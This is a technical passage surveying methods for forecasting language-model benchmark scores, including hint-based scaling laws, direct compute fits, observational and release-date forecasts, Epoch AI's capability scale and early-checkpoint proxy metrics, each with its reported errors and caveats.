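The Stanford team used three kinds of hint. One shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. The third combines the model's predictions for each token with those of a stronger "teacher" model. For the first two, the hint level H runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (the whole solution, without the final answer). For the third, H is the weight given to the teacher's predictions and can go above 1.

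The team then fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels:

Acc = max(F, b + (t − b)·σ(β₁·S + β₂·H + β₃))

Here S is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is a sigmoid. The constants b and t set its bottom and top, and F is the lowest score the formula allows. When S is based on compute, raising H by 1 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). Small models with hints can therefore stand in for larger models without them. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real benchmark.

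The clearest test used Delphi, a ladder of models trained with between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs. On GSM8K, models below 10^22 FLOPs scored 0.5% to 2% without help. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9×10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. A forecast that used a teacher, and was fitted only to models with up to 10^20 FLOPs, came within 3 points of the largest model's score of 25.9%. A standard sigmoid fitted directly to compute and accuracy gave a prediction 13 points too low.

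The team also forecast the scores of released Qwen and Gemma models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Across all the tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points with a standard scaling law. The average of the two solution-based forecasts was more accurate than the standard forecast in 17 of 19 comparisons. In one case, the standard scaling law predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

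A two-step forecast did no better than the standard law. When the team fitted both steps to the small Delphi models alone, the forecast for the largest model was near zero, which was 16 to 24 points too low, because the small models' scores showed no trend that could be used to fit the curve from loss to score.

Hints that make a test easier are useful only if they help more capable models more. As a control, the team simulated giving models the correct answer at random, with probability H. Two models that both score zero without help then get the same score at every value of H, so their scores can't be used to tell which is closer to succeeding.

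The method has several practical limits:

- It needs a correct worked solution to every problem, or a stronger teacher. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the team got the solutions from frontier models that could already solve the problems. For a benchmark beyond current models, people would have to write them.
- Delphi was the only true ladder. The other models came from released families, whose members may differ in more than size. The main results also left out combinations of family and benchmark in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero.
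- Random variation between training runs matters. With three runs at each of the smaller compute budgets, the teacher-based forecasts for Delphi had an average error of 3.3 points. With only the original runs, it was 10.2.
- The tests covered questions with free-form answers, so they don't show whether hints help with the problem of wrong options in multiple-choice tests.

### Checks to run before trusting a forecast

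- Check that several ladder models score clearly above chance. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, guessing has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a score of 27% is not convincing evidence of progress. If all the models are near chance, try larger models or hints, or report that the benchmark can't yet be forecast.
- Plot every task's score against loss separately, even if the forecast is for an average.
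- Use the same training data for the ladder and the target. If the second curve includes models trained on other data, fit it again without them and see how far the forecast moves.
- If the forecast uses validation loss, repeat it with a different validation text. A large change means that the result depends on an arbitrary choice.
- For multiple-choice tests, track the probability of the strongest wrong option on each question. If it rises as fast as that of the right option, a falling task loss may not bring higher accuracy.
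- For long answers marked by exact match, calculate how the score would change if the probability of each token were slightly higher or lower.
- Keep the prompts, answer format, number of options and software version the same for every model, and check a sample of the marked answers by hand.

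## Other ways to forecast benchmark scores

A forecaster can predict benchmark scores without first predicting loss, and can sometimes do so without training a ladder of models. The choice of method depends on the available data, which may be the forecaster's own training runs, other developers' published scores, or early checkpoints from a run already under way.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

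With a ladder, the simplest alternative is to skip the loss. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a team at Apple fitted one formula relating accuracy Q to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy rises towards 100%. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

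Q′ = (Q − chance)/(1 − chance)

Suppose a ladder model scores 47.5% on a four-option test. Q′ is then 0.30, and −ln Q′ is 1.20. If α is 0.2, using 100 times as much compute divides 1.20 by 2.5, which gives 0.48. That makes Q′ 0.62, so the forecast score is 71%.

The team fitted the direct formula to models trained with up to 6×10^21 FLOPs and predicted the scores of larger ones with a mean relative error of 2.0%. Two-step forecasts for the same models had errors of 6.4% with a sigmoid as the second curve and 6.7% with a straight line. On average, the direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points and the two-step forecasts by 4.4 to 4.7.

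This was a short extrapolation. The largest held-out model used 6.7 times the cut-off compute, while Meta's forecast for Llama 3 covered a factor of 3,800. The team also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the formula can't forecast scores on a benchmark where every ladder model performs near chance. Bhagia and colleagues had poor results with a one-step fit, but they used a different formula and extrapolated much further.

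The 2.0% may also understate the method's usual error. The direct formula's average error was 4.7% across all twelve of the study's benchmarks, but 1.9% on the six multiple-choice tests alone. The comparison with two-step forecasts may therefore have left out harder tests such as GSM8K (9.7% error) and LBPP, a programming test (13.4%).

The team thinks two-step models extrapolate worse because the second step amplifies errors from the first. As evidence, the paper states that these models often fitted the training data better and still extrapolated worse. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the two-step sigmoid fitted better than a more flexible direct curve but extrapolated worse. In the published averages, however, the direct formula fitted the training data better, explaining 98.6% of the variation, compared with 97.4% and 94.3% for the two-step models. Some of the two-step models' disadvantage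 may therefore come from a poorer fit.

Direct fits have one clear advantage, which is that they work for tests with no obvious task loss. On HumanEval, the team extended the formula to predict the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with a relative error of 7.9% on held-out results. Another version replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, so that it can cover over-trained models:

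−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Its relative error was 6.4% on models that were larger or more heavily over-trained than those in the fit. Like the two-step method, these formulas hold only for one data mixture. Models trained on C4 alone stayed at chance on mathematics and programming.

A forecaster who already has a ladder can fit the direct formula with almost no extra work. If the direct and two-step forecasts differ greatly, at least one of them is wrong.

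### Using other developers' models

A forecaster without a ladder can use published scores instead. Model families (sets of models of different sizes from one developer) differ in how much they gain from the same compute, so a single curve from compute to score fits them badly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by relating compute to a few general capabilities, and those capabilities to scores.

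The study applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. This method finds the weighted averages of the scores that best capture the differences between models, and it reduced the scores to three numbers per model. The three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly general ability, the second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

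Two equations then connect compute to the score on a new task:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

Score = h·σ(β·S + α)

S is the set of three capability numbers, and σ is the sigmoid function. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families and describe how efficiently each family turns compute into capability. The constants in the second equation are the same for every family, so the forecaster can fit them to dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family. The fitted value of h, which sets the top of the curve, was usually 1.

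In the main tests, the team fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4×10^22 FLOPs) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tests included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. Predictions based on the capability numbers were much more accurate than those based on compute, even when the models used for fitting did poorly on the tasks. The method also predicted how much models would gain from writing out their reasoning before answering. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024, and they remained accurate for 20 models released over the next four months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

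However, these tests don't show that the method can forecast a score before training, because the team calculated S for each larger model from its actual scores on the standard benchmarks. The method therefore used far more information than a forecast from compute does, and the comparison mainly shows that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. To forecast an untrained model's scores, a developer has to estimate S from compute, which requires smaller models from the same family.

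The method is still useful for tests that are expensive to run. It used GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its results on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. The models used in the fit had all scored at least 10 points lower than GPT-4. The method also needs few models, since 12 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same predictions as all 47.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that the approach fits poorly and predicts weakly because it has too many family-specific coefficients. In their alternative, extra parameters and training tokens have the same effect on skills in every family, and families differ only in their starting level. Their model also produces a prediction interval for each score.

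### Forecasting agents by release date

Developers no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so outsiders often have to forecast from release dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method used either compute or release date as its input. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of capability. This measure was either the first of Ruan's three numbers or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

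The team repeatedly fitted each method to older models and tested it on the best of the newer ones. The table shows the typical errors in percentage points:

| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo rating | Through general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Adding an intermediate step made forecasts more accurate in three of the four cases and considerably less accurate in the other. Release date probably worked well as a predictor because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. The errors are noisy because each test period contained only a few leading models, and some periods lasted just two months.

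For its real forecasts, the team predicted Elo rating from release date, and then score from Elo rating, because ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. It made two forecasts for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. The first, 54%, assumed the team's own simple set-up, in which the model had only basic tools and at most 50 messages. The second, 87%, assumed the best published set-up. The set-up greatly affects scores, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple one and 62% with the best published one.

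The higher forecast was fairly close but somewhat optimistic. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, among the best results at the time. The team had expected any error to be an underestimate, because its method ignored the gains from longer reasoning. Anthropic's figure is not a test of the lower forecast, which applies only to the simple set-up.

The team also forecast scores of 55% to 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks where 1 is human expert level. It expected models to reach expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is little use for planning, but it fairly reflects how little data the team had.

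### Scores after post-training

Ladder forecasts usually predict the scores of base models, which are trained only to predict text. Before release, developers train these models further to follow instructions and reason, and this post-training can raise scores a lot. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model's training compute to estimate the scores that developers can reach after post-training.

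One study collected results for about 7,000 models and fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. At 10^24 FLOPs, the attainable scores were 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science). Base models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on IFEval and MATH, so a forecast of a base model's score on either of those two is likely to understate the released model's score.

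To test whether the curves hold over time, the team fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. If a curve still holds, about 98% of the newer models should score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. But the check covered only levels of compute that both periods shared, so it provides little evidence about larger models. Including compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

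The curve for mathematics kept rising between 2022 and 2026. Over that period, the estimated attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The figure of 54% for MATH at 10^24 FLOPs is therefore probably far too low now. For mathematics, a forecaster should use only recent models and expect even those to become outdated quickly.

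### Epoch AI's common scale

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, has worked on such forecasts for several years. In 2024 its researcher David Owen studied how predictable benchmark scores are and, according to Pimpale and colleagues, found that average performance on BIG-Bench was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. Later papers differ on the input to the forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes it as compute, while Ruan and colleagues mention both loss and compute. Both may be right, because Pimpale and colleagues took from Owen a measure called scaled compute, which is the smallest amount of compute that could reach the loss the Chinchilla formula estimates for a model.

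Epoch AI's more recent work deals with another problem, which is that benchmarks wear out. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark can't show further progress, and a new one has too short a history to extrapolate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale:

Score = σ(a·(C − D))

C is the model's capability (not compute), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Not every model was tested on every benchmark, but the tests overlapped enough to compare them all, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other. The zero point of the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande.

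On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The formula doesn't use dates or compute, so the steady trend isn't built in.

To forecast a score, the forecaster extends the capability trend and puts the result into the formula. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 3.0 and a steepness of 4, for example, GPT-5 would score about 20%. A year later, the best model should have a capability of 3.20 and score 69%.

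The scale has several weaknesses for this purpose:

- A single number hides specialization. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The team suggests that simply extending the trend on one benchmark may sometimes work better.
- The scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Forecasts for those benchmarks would then be too low.
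- The trend can change. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Fitting two straight lines instead of one gives 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability rose faster from around the time reasoning models appeared. It noted that the acceleration may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

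Progress may have sped up again since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the best models gained 1.1 units a year instead of 0.55, the score on the invented benchmark would rise from 20% to 95% in a year.

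METR's own trend is also a forecast by date rather than by compute. It tracks the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people usually take. Ho and colleagues note that the horizon's doubling time may have shortened from 7 months to 4 in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

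### Using a run's early checkpoints

Once training has started, the developer's best evidence about the target model is the model itself. Early checkpoints may still score close to chance, but they can show whether the model is starting to follow the reasoning needed for a task.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* computes its proxies from solutions written by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model. The model being tested reads each solution without writing anything, and the researchers measure its predictions at each token. One measure is whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely ones, and another is how uncertain the model was. They can also give more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 possible proxies, all from a single pass through the text.

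No single proxy works best on every benchmark, so the researchers chose one for each, using only the early checkpoints. They fitted each proxy to the first half of these checkpoints and kept the one that best predicted the second half. They then used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B's training to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many.

Across ten benchmarks, the proxies' predictions had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for predictions from the number of training steps. The average error for general loss was also more than twice that of the proxies. The proxies gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks, but they avoided the largest errors. On HellaSwag, for example, their error was 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for general loss and 10.5 for training steps.

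The comparison may make the proxies look better than they would in a real forecast. The researchers seem to have used the actual loss and proxy values from the final checkpoint, which a developer wouldn't yet have, whereas the number of training steps is known in advance. In a separate test, the proxies could be predicted across about a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of their range.

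The evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from one model with 7 billion parameters and from fairly easy multiple-choice tests. It doesn't show whether the method works on hard reasoning benchmarks or when extrapolating from small models to large ones. The proxies also helped with choosing training data. With tiny models that used about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, they correctly predicted more than 85% of the time which of two datasets would give the better 1-billion-parameter model.

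Another option is to train a neural network to predict accuracy curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained one on 144 public training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the rest with an average error of 2.0 points across 66 tasks. Logistic curves given the true loss had an average error of 3.6 points.
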